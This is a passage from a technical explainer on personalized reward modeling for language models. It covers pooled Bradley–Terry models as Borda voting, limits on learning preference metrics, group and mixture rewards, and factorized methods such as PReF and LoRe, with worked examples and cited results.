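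The formula also assumes that w is the only unknown. Longer answers tend to have more headings and lists, so it is hard to tell whether Ruth dislikes length or layout. If the differences in length and layout between the two answers in each pair have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight rises by a factor of about 2.3, from 0.52 to 1.18 after 15 comparisons.

### Do personal rankings of chat models differ?

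Gârbacea and colleagues used the Arena votes to rank 20 chat models separately for each of the 115 active users, once with Bradley–Terry scores and once with Elo ratings. The average Spearman rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 for Bradley–Terry and 0.43 for Elo. They conclude that people's preferences differ so much that an overall ranking is misleading for most users.

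But the rankings would differ even if everyone had the same taste, because each one rests on so few votes. There are so many ways to order 20 models that picking out one takes 61 bits, and 59 votes at 80% consistency carry about 16. With 59 votes, each model takes part in only about six comparisons, so the standard error of its reward is roughly 2/√6, or 0.8. Suppose all users agree and the models' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is about 100 Elo points. The expected correlation between one user's estimates and the true rewards is then

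0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.6

For a user with 25 votes it would be 0.43, the same as the average that Gârbacea and colleagues found for Elo. Noise could therefore account for much of the gap, although the standard deviation of 0.6 is an assumption, and noise would explain less if the true value were larger. Kirk and colleagues found considerable noise in rankings of PRISM's 21 models even with random samples of 100 people.

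The Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 is too low for this explanation, but it probably reflects a problem with the fit. A user with 25 votes sees each model two or three times on average, so some models are likely to win or lose every comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model then has no finite estimate for them. Elo ratings computed from the same votes correlate with the overall ranking at 0.43, so the votes do bear some relation to it. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths personal rankings toward the overall one, but each user's ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so any smoothing should pull them toward equality.

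A direct test would split each user's votes in half and check whether a ranking fitted to one half predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does. Gârbacea and colleagues ran a related test, predicting users' ratings of the models from the topics and style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, the average error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average rating for everyone. Pure noise can't be predicted from how a person writes, so this is some evidence that users really differ. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had also used those users to choose the predictor's design, which makes the result look better than it should.

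The evidence that groups differ is stronger. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that rankings from a later set of Arena votes vary much more between languages than between random groups of votes. In rankings for particular language families, the top five models overall were an average of 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. The 115 active users all wrote in English, so language can't explain the differences among them.

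### When more people don't help

If Ruth won't answer more questions, an engineer could ask other people. Their answers generally help the engineer learn only what Ruth has in common with them, and sometimes not even that. Work on the ideal point model shows this most clearly.

In the *ideal point model*, each item is a point whose coordinates are its features, and each person has an ideal point, the combination of features they like best. A person prefers whichever of two items is closer to their ideal point. If Ruth's ideal answer has 40 words, she prefers 60 words to 300, but she also prefers 40 words to five. A reward that adds a fixed amount for brevity can't represent this, because it always favors the shorter answer.

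The model needs a way to measure distance. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, use the Mahalanobis distance between an item x and the ideal point u:

distance = √((x − u)ᵀ M (x − u))

The matrix M sets how much each feature matters and how features interact. If M is the identity matrix, the distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Xu and Davenport give the example of a shoe buyer who may want one material at $50 and a different one at $200. Straight-line distance can't capture this preference because it treats price and material separately.

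With d features, M contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, and the ideal point adds another d. For ten features that is 65 numbers, far too many to learn from one person's 15 answers. But people often agree about which items are similar, so researchers have assumed that everyone shares the same M, called the *metric*, and differs only in their ideal point. Earlier work proved that a large group's combined answers are then enough to learn the metric, as long as each person answers a number of questions roughly proportional to d.

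Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each person makes d or fewer comparisons, the data generally provide no information about the metric, even with infinitely many people. Every possible metric fits everyone's answers perfectly with a suitable choice of ideal points. This is true even if people report exactly how much closer one item is than the other, rather than just which is closer. The proof requires the items to be in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. Almost any set of points chosen at random satisfies this.

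The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions, say length and warmth. Suppose Ruth compares A with B and C with D, and reports the exact difference in squared distance for each pair. Under any given metric, each report places her ideal point somewhere on a straight line. If the two lines aren't parallel, they cross at an ideal point that explains both reports. A different metric tilts and shifts the lines, but they still cross somewhere, so Ruth's reports can't rule out any metric.

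A third report, comparing A with C, adds a third line. With the correct metric all three lines meet at one point, but with a wrong one they usually form a triangle and no ideal point fits, so the engineer needs this third report to test the metric. If Omar and a million others each make only two comparisons, the engineer still can't test a metric, because each person adds a new ideal point that can sit where their two lines cross.

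If people only say which item they prefer, each answer places the ideal point on one side of a line. When two of these lines cross, the two regions always overlap, so two answers again fit any metric.

#### The exception

The result changes if the items have a simpler structure. Suppose some people compare answers that differ only in length, so all their items lie on one line through the space of features. Locating an ideal point along a line takes a single number, so a second exact report from each person provides information about the metric. Other people can compare items along other lines, and the engineer can combine the results to recover the full metric. With ten features, this takes at least 55 different lines.

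Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten features and 80 lines. The simulated people gave noisy choices instead of exact differences, but two comparisons per person still recovered the metric well when there were enough people. Real responses won't lie exactly on lines, and in the simulations, performance could break down when the items were too far from them.

Even when this works, it reveals only what people share. An engineer who already knows the metric still can't locate Ruth's ideal point with far fewer than d comparisons from her.

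It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Bose and colleagues represent each response with 4,096 numbers, and the 40 most active workers in the summarization data labeled about 4,000 pairs each on average, fewer than the number of dimensions. Real texts are probably not in general position, though, and a model can predict many choices without recovering the metric exactly. Wang and colleagues also let each person's ideal point be anywhere, so their result doesn't rule out learning the metric if tastes follow a known pattern, such as a few tight clusters.

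### Why a separate model for each person fails

Rezk and colleagues fitted a separate small neural network to each person's comparisons alone. On PRISM, where new users had 14.5 comparisons each, these models predicted 52.8% of held-out choices, barely better than guessing. A pooled reward model predicted 77.9%. On the summaries, where new workers had 100 comparisons each, the separate models did slightly better than the pooled one, with 76.8% against 73.7%. The pooled figure varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the advantage is uncertain. The summaries also involve a single task, which makes a person's past choices a better guide to later ones.

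The pooled model does well on PRISM because people agree about a lot. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave lower scores to responses that refused to engage with the prompt. A separate model for Ruth has to learn this from her own 15 answers, and she may never have seen a refusal. With so few answers, her model is also likely to fit noise.

A better approach is to start from what people share and learn only how Ruth differs, but this is also limited when she has given few answers. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 took part in a blind test of four language models. One model was trained on everyone's scores, and another also learned a personal adjustment for each participant. When participants chose the best of four opening responses, they picked the personal model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one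 28.5% and an untuned one 22.0%. After longer conversations, their rankings of the personal and pooled models no longer differed significantly. Changes in taste probably don't explain the small gain, because 92% of participants said their 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

Any remedy has to limit which tastes are possible before Ruth answers anything. An engineer might assume that people fall into eight equally common groups. Finding Ruth's group then takes 3 bits, or at least 11 answers if she is 80% consistent. Bose and colleagues instead use shared base reward functions, which leave only a handful of weights to learn for each user. A prior centered on the pooled reward is a weaker assumption, since enough answers from Ruth can override it. But if her taste doesn't fit the groups or the base reward functions, the model will keep getting some of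 her choices wrong no matter how many questions she answers.

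## Deciding whose comparisons to pool

Ruth's 15 answers are too few to fit a reward model, so most of what the model learns has to come from other people's comparisons. An engineer can pool everyone's comparisons, or only those from people who choose the way Ruth does. Pooling all of them gives the most data, but when people disagree, the pooled reward can differ from the average of what they want.

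### What a pooled reward model learns from a disagreement

Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A with a reward gap of 1, and 30% prefer answer B with a gap of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the larger group picks A with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, and someone in the smaller group picks it with probability σ(−3), or 4.7%. Over all users, the share of choices for A is

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

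A pooled reward model fits this with a gap of 0.10 in A's favor. But the average reward gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, which favors B. The two gaps favor different options because the logistic curve flattens out, so a gap of 3 moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50% as a gap of 1 does.

A is the wrong answer only if these rewards can be meaningfully averaged, which requires one unit of reward to be worth the same to everybody. Comparisons can't establish this, because the Bradley–Terry model measures each person's rewards in units of that person's own noise. Suppose the smaller group cares no more about the choice than the larger one but answers with a third of the noise. Then both groups' gaps are 1 in common units, and A has the higher average reward by 0.4. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly objects that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how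 much an improvement matters.

Ratings don't make rewards comparable across people either, because people may use the same scale differently, as *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out. Averaging rewards across people requires treating their units as comparable, and most of the work below simply assumes that they are.

### Pooling as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a random user prefers the response to one of the alternatives. This matches a well-known voting rule of the same name. The result follows because the best-fitting model predicts the same number of wins for each response as that response had in the data. If people see every pair equally often, a response with more wins must have a higher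 reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose users compare three answers about sleep. Sixty percent rank the brief one first, the medium one second and the long one last. The other 40% want a plan, so they rank the medium one first, the long one second and the brief one last. Each user's choices are consistent.

| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Borda count |
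|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model puts the medium answer first, although 60% of users prefer the brief one to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other head to head. One could defend the result as a compromise, since nobody ranks the medium answer last. It is harder to defend why the result should depend on the long answer, which nobody ranks first. If the engineer leaves the long answer out of the comparisons, the brief answer wins 60 to 40.

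Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Even with unlimited comparisons, changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them.

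Borda counting also gives users a reason to vote tactically. A user who wants the brief answer to win can vote for the long answer over the medium one, which lowers the medium answer's count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how pooling can harm a minority, using the example of an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave the grants out. This saves most users a little reading, but some of the others may not find out how to pay for college.

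Average reward would favor mentioning the grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful. They prove that the two methods rank responses the same way when people's deviations from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because people's opinions differ far more about one answer than about the others.

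### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who answered. For example, users in the 70/30 population choose A 52.6% of the time, and so would users in a population where everyone prefers A with a gap of 0.10. The anonymous answers from the two populations look the same, even though the average reward favors B in the first and A in the second. Collecting more anonymous comparisons therefore can't determine which option has the higher average reward.

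Asking the same user to repeat a comparison can distinguish these populations. In the first, two different users disagree about A and B 49.9% of the time, but one user asked twice gives different answers only 30.2% of the time. In the second, both figures are 49.9%. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the difference between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, although telling noise from indifference also requires a "no preference" option. They tested their method only on simulated data.

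#### Two remedies and what they need

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction for which the engineer needs to know only that two comparisons came from the same person. A second model learns from these linked comparisons how likely one person is to make both choices. The engineer uses it to estimate V, the variance of the reward gap across users, and trains the language model with the approximation

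share choosing A ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

Here m is the average reward gap and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic curve. In a simulation, the correction brought the trained model closer to the ideal one, especially when the correction was stronger than the theory suggests. But it can also make the estimate worse. In the 70/30 example, it would raise the estimated gap in A's favor from 0.10 to about 0.17, because the variance doesn't reflect that all the strong preferences are for B.

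Their exact remedy needs much more data. A person of every type has to answer every comparison, and the engineer keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous choice is A rather than B are e raised to the sum of everyone's reward gaps, so the engineer can calculate the average gap from those odds. For ten users in the same 70/30 proportions, the gaps add up to 7 × 1 − 3 × 3, or −2, so they agree on B about seven times as often as on A. But all ten agree only about once in 10,000 comparisons.

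Shirali and colleagues tested this on chatbot responses with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous answers ranked pairs in the same order as the average reward 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary pooled model. The researchers got unanimous answers by repeatedly sampling each simulated user's choice until all three agreed, a process real people would be unlikely to tolerate. They also proved that, with more than three types, no exact method of this kind can use the comparisons on which people disagree. As a more practical alternative, they suggested training a reward model for each type and averaging the results.

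### From one reward to several

#### Known groups

If an engineer already knows which group each user belongs to, they can simply sort the comparisons by group and fit a Bradley–Terry model to each set. This works well when the groups have different tastes. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 users in four equal groups. Each group liked either elementary or PhD-level explanations, and either humorous or serious ones. A pooled model predicted 50.5% of held-out choices, no better than guessing, while separate models for the four groups predicted 92.2%.

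Real groups are rarely so uniform. An engineer may know a user's language, age or profession, but people who match on all three can still disagree about whether an answer should be brief. The advantage of known groups is that the engineer can place Ruth in one before she answers any comparisons.

#### Groups inferred from the answers

Without group labels, an engineer can look for groups in users' choices. A common procedure starts by assigning users at random to several reward models. Each model trains on comparisons from its own users, and then each user moves to the model that best predicts some of their choices not used in training. The engineer repeats the training and reassignment until the groups stop changing.

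The result depends on how well the procedure finds the groups. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, an existing method of this kind reached only 68.8%, even though the four groups were distinct and each user had 1,300 comparisons. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) found that, for models trained to recommend movies, the benefit of grouping users depended critically on the quality of the groups.

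Kim and colleagues then found that they didn't need a separate model for each group. They trained one model by *federated averaging*, in which a copy of the model trains on each user's data and a server averages the copies. This shared model started at 50.4%. After ten training steps on each user's own comparisons, the resulting personal models reached 93.5%. The four group models reached 91.5% after the same ten steps.

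Their explanation is that training on everyone's data makes the model sensitive to how humorous or advanced a response is, but opposite tastes cancel when the server averages the copies. The shared model therefore has only small reward gaps, which a few steps can reverse. A group model starts with gaps several times as large, so its mistakes are harder to correct. An ordinary pooled model, trained on all the data in one place, also had large gaps and reached only 52.2% after ten steps.

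The same pattern appeared, less clearly, in the choices of 34 real people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. After 240 steps of personal training, models that started from inferred groups predicted 57.1% of held-out choices. Those that started from a shared model predicted 63.0%, or 64.4% when the researchers balanced the groups during shared training. With 1,700 test comparisons, the gain from balancing could easily be chance, but the gap between the group and shared starting points is probably real. Each person had given thousands of answers, far more than Ruth will.

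#### Mixtures

A few comparisons may not show clearly which group a person belongs to. A *mixture* model handles this by giving each user a probability of belonging to each group. Suppose one group prefers brief answers and the other prefers long ones, the groups are equally common, and members follow their group's taste 80% of the time. If Ruth picks the brief answer in two comparisons out of three, the odds are 4 to 1 that she belongs to the first group. Her comparisons then count 80% toward that group's reward model and 20% toward the other's. The engineer refits both models, recalculates everyone's probabilities and repeats.

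Kim and colleagues tried a version with such partial memberships, but it predicted the real annotators' choices no better than fixed groups did, at 57.0%. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) go further in *PAL* and describe each user as a blend of several typical tastes, which amounts to giving each user continuous weights. They also point out that many preference datasets come from annotators who followed rigid rubrics, which removes the differences in taste that these methods need.

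Even unlimited data may not determine which groups exist. Fang and colleagues describe a proof that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not identifiable in general, meaning that different mixtures can produce the same choices. But if the population consists of exactly two types and people compare every pair among at least five items, the choices determine both types, except in rare special cases. Chatbot data don't meet these conditions, because most responses appear in only one comparison. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that discovering hidden types requires preferences among three responses instead of two.

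#### A few rewards that match the split of opinion

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small set of weighted reward models without trying to find the true groups. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it, a property called *pairwise calibration*. If 70% of annotators prefer the brief answer, reward models with 70% of the total weight should also score it higher. The method doesn't require annotators' identities, but several people have to judge each pair.

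They build the set one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response.
2. Subtract the current set's prediction from the true share for each pair.
3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors, add it to the set and readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the predictions stop improving on data held back from training.

A small set of people can be enough to estimate how a whole population would split on a question. If an engineer could copy the true reward functions of k randomly chosen people, the split in their votes would differ from the true split by an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error would therefore be at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of people required grows in inverse proportion to the acceptable squared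 error.

In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the split of opinion on new prompts better than any single model could. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the researchers counted only which response a model scored higher, so a single model could predict only 0% or 100% for each pair. Normally, a single Bradley–Terry model can predict a split such as 70% directly. The advantage of several models is that each ranks responses consistently, so an engineer can train a different language model on each and let users choose.

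Matching every split doesn't guarantee that any of the models suits Ruth. Suppose half of all users prefer brief answers to detailed ones, and half prefer formal answers to casual ones. Two equally weighted models, one favoring brief, formal answers and the other detailed, casual ones, would match both splits. But if half of the users want brief, casual answers and the other half want detailed, formal ones, neither model would suit anyone.

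### Protecting small groups

Dividing people into groups leaves the smallest groups with the least data. A standard bound on the error of a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons has a bound about ten times as large as it would if it supplied all of them.

This undermines a popular method for protecting minorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* fits a reward model to each known group, then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. If that group's reward model is poor, the training optimizes the wrong reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served the minority roughly as well as the majority.

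Their alternative learns one set of features from everyone's comparisons and learns each group's weights on those features only from that group's comparisons. They tested it on movie reviews and math problems, using programs to simulate both groups' choices. For the reviews, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was mostly positive but also short. For the math problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the minority also liked detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score for the language model's responses.

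| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared features | Math: separate models | Math: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

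Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On the math problems, it hurt once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the minority then had enough comparisons of its own and the shared features restricted its model. The scores for separate math models fell before they rose, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the scores.

Kim and colleagues' shared model had a related problem. When they changed the four groups from equal sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5 users, its accuracy after ten personal training steps fell from 93.5% to 61.8%. The larger groups' tastes no longer canceled out, so the model started with a strong bias that ten steps couldn't reverse. Drawing users equally from each group during shared training restored the accuracy to 92.4%. Without this balancing, doubling the shared training still raised accuracy to 90.6%. Balancing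 worked almost as well when the researchers sorted users into two or three groups instead of the true four.

Protecting the worst-served group also requires comparing reward levels between groups, but each group's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards may make another group the worst served. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where the zero points are set. An engineer can set them by convention, for example by measuring each group's improvement over the original language model, but choosing a convention is a decision about fairness that the comparisons don't determine.

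Putting all the weight on one group can leave everyone else poorly served. *APPA* (2026) instead tracks how well the language model has served each group so far and gives more weight to those it has served badly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that such adaptive weights served the worst-off group better than a plain average did, with little or no loss for the others. Even accurate rewards don't guarantee equal treatment. In experiments with simulated robots, *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that some users' rewards were much harder to optimize than others'.

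### Groups or individuals

Grouping people gives each model more data, but everyone in a group gets the same reward function. How much this disadvantages Ruth depends on how far her taste is from her group's average and on how many comparisons she has made.

Suppose the weights that people in Ruth's group give to brevity have a standard deviation of s. With plenty of data, an engineer can learn the group's average almost exactly, so using it for Ruth gives a typical error of s. An estimate from her own n answers has a standard error of at least 2/√n, and this minimum equals s when n is 4/s². If s is 0.3, Ruth has to make at least 44 comparisons before her own answers are a better guide than the group's average, but if s is 1, four may be enough.

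This assumes that Ruth is in the right group. A few answers may put her in the wrong one, and if the groups have opposite tastes, her model would then favor the opposite of what she likes. A pooled model would be safer for her, since it would only be indifferent.

Using more groups reduces the differences within each one, but it also leaves less data for each group's model and requires more answers to place a new user. For someone who has given a dozen answers, a few broad groups are therefore more realistic than many narrow ones. The reward function learned for Ruth's group can also serve as the prior for her own.

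## Learning shared reward components and individual weights

Unlike a group's reward function, a weighted sum of shared base reward functions can differ for every person. One base reward function might score brevity and another warmth. User i's reward for response y to prompt x is then:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Here φ_1 to φ_J are the base reward functions and λ_i1 to λ_iJ are user i's weights. The Bradley–Terry formula turns reward gaps into choice probabilities as before:

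P(user i prefers A to B) = σ(λ_i · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)))

The software learns the base reward functions and the user weights together, from comparisons labeled with who made them, so the engineer doesn't have to name qualities such as brevity or warmth in advance.

Three teams proposed this model at about the same time in 2025. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* called it PReF, and Bose and colleagues called it LoRe. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) called the base reward functions "reward features". The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film from the ratings of many other people.

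### How other people's answers fill a gap

The table shows four people's reward gaps for three pairs of responses. A positive number means the person prefers the first response in the pair.

| | Brief or detailed | Warm or neutral | Brief and neutral, or detailed and warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Mina | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Leo | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ruth | 1 | −1 | ? |

Ruth hasn't judged the last pair. For each of the other people, the gap on the last pair equals the gap on the first pair minus the gap on the second. If Ruth follows the same rule, her gap is 1 − (−1) = 2, and she has an 88% probability of picking the brief, neutral answer. We can learn how the three pairs are related from the other people's answers, even though none of them shares Ruth's taste.

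The rule holds because two base reward functions, brevity and warmth, generate every number in the table. Each person's weights are their first two gaps. Leo's row also fits the rule, which is evidence that two base reward functions are enough. Omar's and Mina's rows alone would not show this, because almost any two people's rows fit some rule of this kind.

Real data contain inconsistent choices instead of reward gaps, and most cells are empty, so finding the pattern takes many more people and pairs.

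### Training PReF

PReF learns the base reward functions in five steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Enter 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second.
2. Apply *singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard method that splits a table into a sum of simple patterns, strongest first. Each pattern is one number per user multiplied by one number per pair. Keep the J strongest.
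3. Use the users' numbers as starting weights and the pairs' numbers as starting gaps in the base rewards.
4. Train a neural network to reproduce those gaps from the text of the prompts and responses.
5. Adjust the network and the user weights together to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squares of the user weights.

The first three steps give only a rough start, because SVD treats each 0 or 1 as if it were a probability. The last step does the real fitting, and it needs a good start because it multiplies two unknowns. If the model gave user i's choice a probability of p, the gradient pushes the two unknowns as follows:

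push on the user's weights = (1 − p) × (φ(x, w) − φ(x, l))

push on the gaps in the base rewards = (1 − p) × λ_i

The update to the weights depends on the current gaps and vice versa, so if all of them started at 0, none would ever change. From a random start, training can settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. Across ten random seeds, leaving out either the SVD start or the penalty made the results less stable, and the SVD start mattered most for new users. Once the base reward functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, where training can't get stuck at a poor solution in this way.

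The main test used 84 users simulated by GPT-4o. Each user liked two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as concise or verbose and formal or informal. Every user judged the same 100 pairs of responses, and the researchers held out some users and some pairs for testing. They measured performance with ROC AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a pair in which the user preferred the first response than to one in which they preferred the second. Guessing would score 50%. With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher than a pooled reward model. A separate model for each person needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The researchers later reused the base reward functions in a small study with human volunteers.

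#### Why the base reward functions are not unique

People's choices determine only the products of weights and base rewards. If an engineer doubles every base reward and halves every weight, the predictions stay the same. The engineer can also mix the base reward functions, for example by replacing brevity and warmth with their sum and their difference. Ruth's weights were 1 for brevity and −1 for warmth. They become 0 for the sum and 1 for the difference, and her rewards don't change. In matrix notation, with the user weights in Λ and the base rewards in Φ,

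ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

for any invertible matrix R.

PReF's penalty discourages extreme weights but doesn't single out one of these mixtures, because rotating the weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. A learned base reward function therefore may not match any preference a person would recognize.

After learning the base rewards, PReF identified the directions along which they varied most. To see whether these directions were recognizable, it used GPT-4 to describe the responses at each end. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits built into the simulated users.

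### LoRe and weights that sum to one

LoRe starts from an existing reward model, which represents each prompt-response pair as 4,096 numbers. It leaves that model unchanged and learns only how to combine those numbers into a few base reward functions and how to weight those functions for each user. Ten base reward functions require 40,960 shared parameters, plus ten weights per user. Bose and colleagues average the loss over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so someone who answers a lot doesn't dominate the training.

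LoRe also requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and to sum to one, which makes a personal reward a weighted average of the base rewards. If one base reward function favors brevity, Omar can't have a negative weight for it. A user's reward gap between two responses also can't be larger than the largest gap given by any base reward function. Because the weights can't all be zero, LoRe can only represent an indifferent user by combining base reward functions whose weighted reward gaps cancel out.

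Representing opposed tastes therefore requires base reward functions whose gaps have opposite signs. Suppose one function gives the brief sleep answer a gap of 2 and another gives it a gap of −2. Ruth, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, has a gap of 1. Omar, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, has a gap of −1. Someone with equal weights has a gap of 0 and is indifferent.

This doesn't double the number of base reward functions. Three are enough to represent every combination of liking or disliking brevity (b) and warmth (w):

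−b − w, 3b − w and 3w − b

Someone who likes both brevity and warmth splits their weight equally between the second and third base reward functions, which gives b + w. Someone who likes brevity and dislikes warmth splits it equally between the first and second, which gives b − w. In general, LoRe's weights can represent J tastes of limited strength, each either positive or negative, with only J + 1 base reward functions. These functions can be harder to interpret, since none of the three here stands for brevity or warmth alone.

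The limits are useful when a person has given few answers, because even if those answers all agree, LoRe's estimate can't go beyond the most extreme base reward function.

#### LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled reward model and with two other personalization methods, PAL and VPL, on three datasets. The table gives held-out accuracy for people whose comparisons weren't used to learn the base reward functions.

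| Data | New users | Comparisons from each | Pooled | PAL | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 workers | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 people | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least surprising because LoRe assumes exactly the structure that PersonalLLM uses to simulate users. Each simulated user's reward is a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, where the weights are positive and sum to one.

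On the summaries, which real people judged, the gain over the pooled model was 2.4 points. One might expect a gain of about that size when workers follow the same instructions.

The ten-point gain on PRISM is harder to explain, because four answers provide so little information about a person's taste. PAL was nearly as accurate as LoRe for users in the training data (70.8% against 71.0%) and fell behind only for new users, so LoRe may well be better at estimating new users' weights. But the pooled model may also have been weak, since one trained by Rezk and colleagues predicted 77.9% of new users' choices on PRISM, although with different pairs. Later researchers who reran LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM found that both were less accurate for new users than a pooled model.

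### What the data must contain

#### Several people judging the same pair

PReF's first steps require different users to judge some of the same pairs. If only one person judges each pair, no two users have an entry in the same column, so SVD cannot find shared patterns. The strongest patterns it returns then correspond to the individual users who answered most often.

PRISM has this problem because its participants wrote their own prompts. PReF therefore added synthetic judgments. It selected 2,262 controversial prompts and paired one PRISM response to each with a version that a language model had rewritten to suit a randomly chosen participant. For each pair, GPT-4o used the profiles of 50 participants to predict which response each would prefer. This produced about 110,000 judgments, or 3% of the full table.

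PReF's results on PRISM are therefore based on GPT-4o's predictions of what people with certain profiles would choose, while LoRe's are based on the participants' own scores, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. LoRe doesn't need overlap because it never builds the table. It relies on the existing reward model to represent similar texts with similar numbers, so that Ruth's choice between recipes and Omar's choice between poems can both help train the same base reward function.

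Having different users judge the same pair is useful only where they disagree. Chen and colleagues examined Pick-a-Pic, a large set of choices between AI-generated images. More than one user had judged 12,487 of the pairs in its training set, and users disagreed on only 701 of these.

#### Who made each choice

One possible shortcut is to train an ordinary pooled model and then refit only its final layer to each user. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each user either liked or disliked each feature, which made 8,192 users possible. Their model had to learn its own features from 60,829 training pairs, without seeing the 13 used to define the users' preferences.

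With ten answers from each of 500 new users, the reward-feature model correctly predicted about 70% of held-out choices. Refitting the pooled model did not improve its predictions. A pooled model apparently discards the distinctions people disagree about, so the training data have to record who made each choice.

In a test closer to real preferences, the "users" were reward models that other researchers had trained on human choices, and Barreto and colleagues held out one at a time. With 50 answers from the held-out model, their method matched or beat both pooled versions in most cases. They had first removed the pairs on which nearly all the reward models agreed, so personal differences mattered more than they normally would.

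#### Many people, and several answers from each

Barreto and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among people. For a given reward model, their bound on the gap between its error on the training data and its error on the whole population is roughly proportional to

√((within / n + between) / m)

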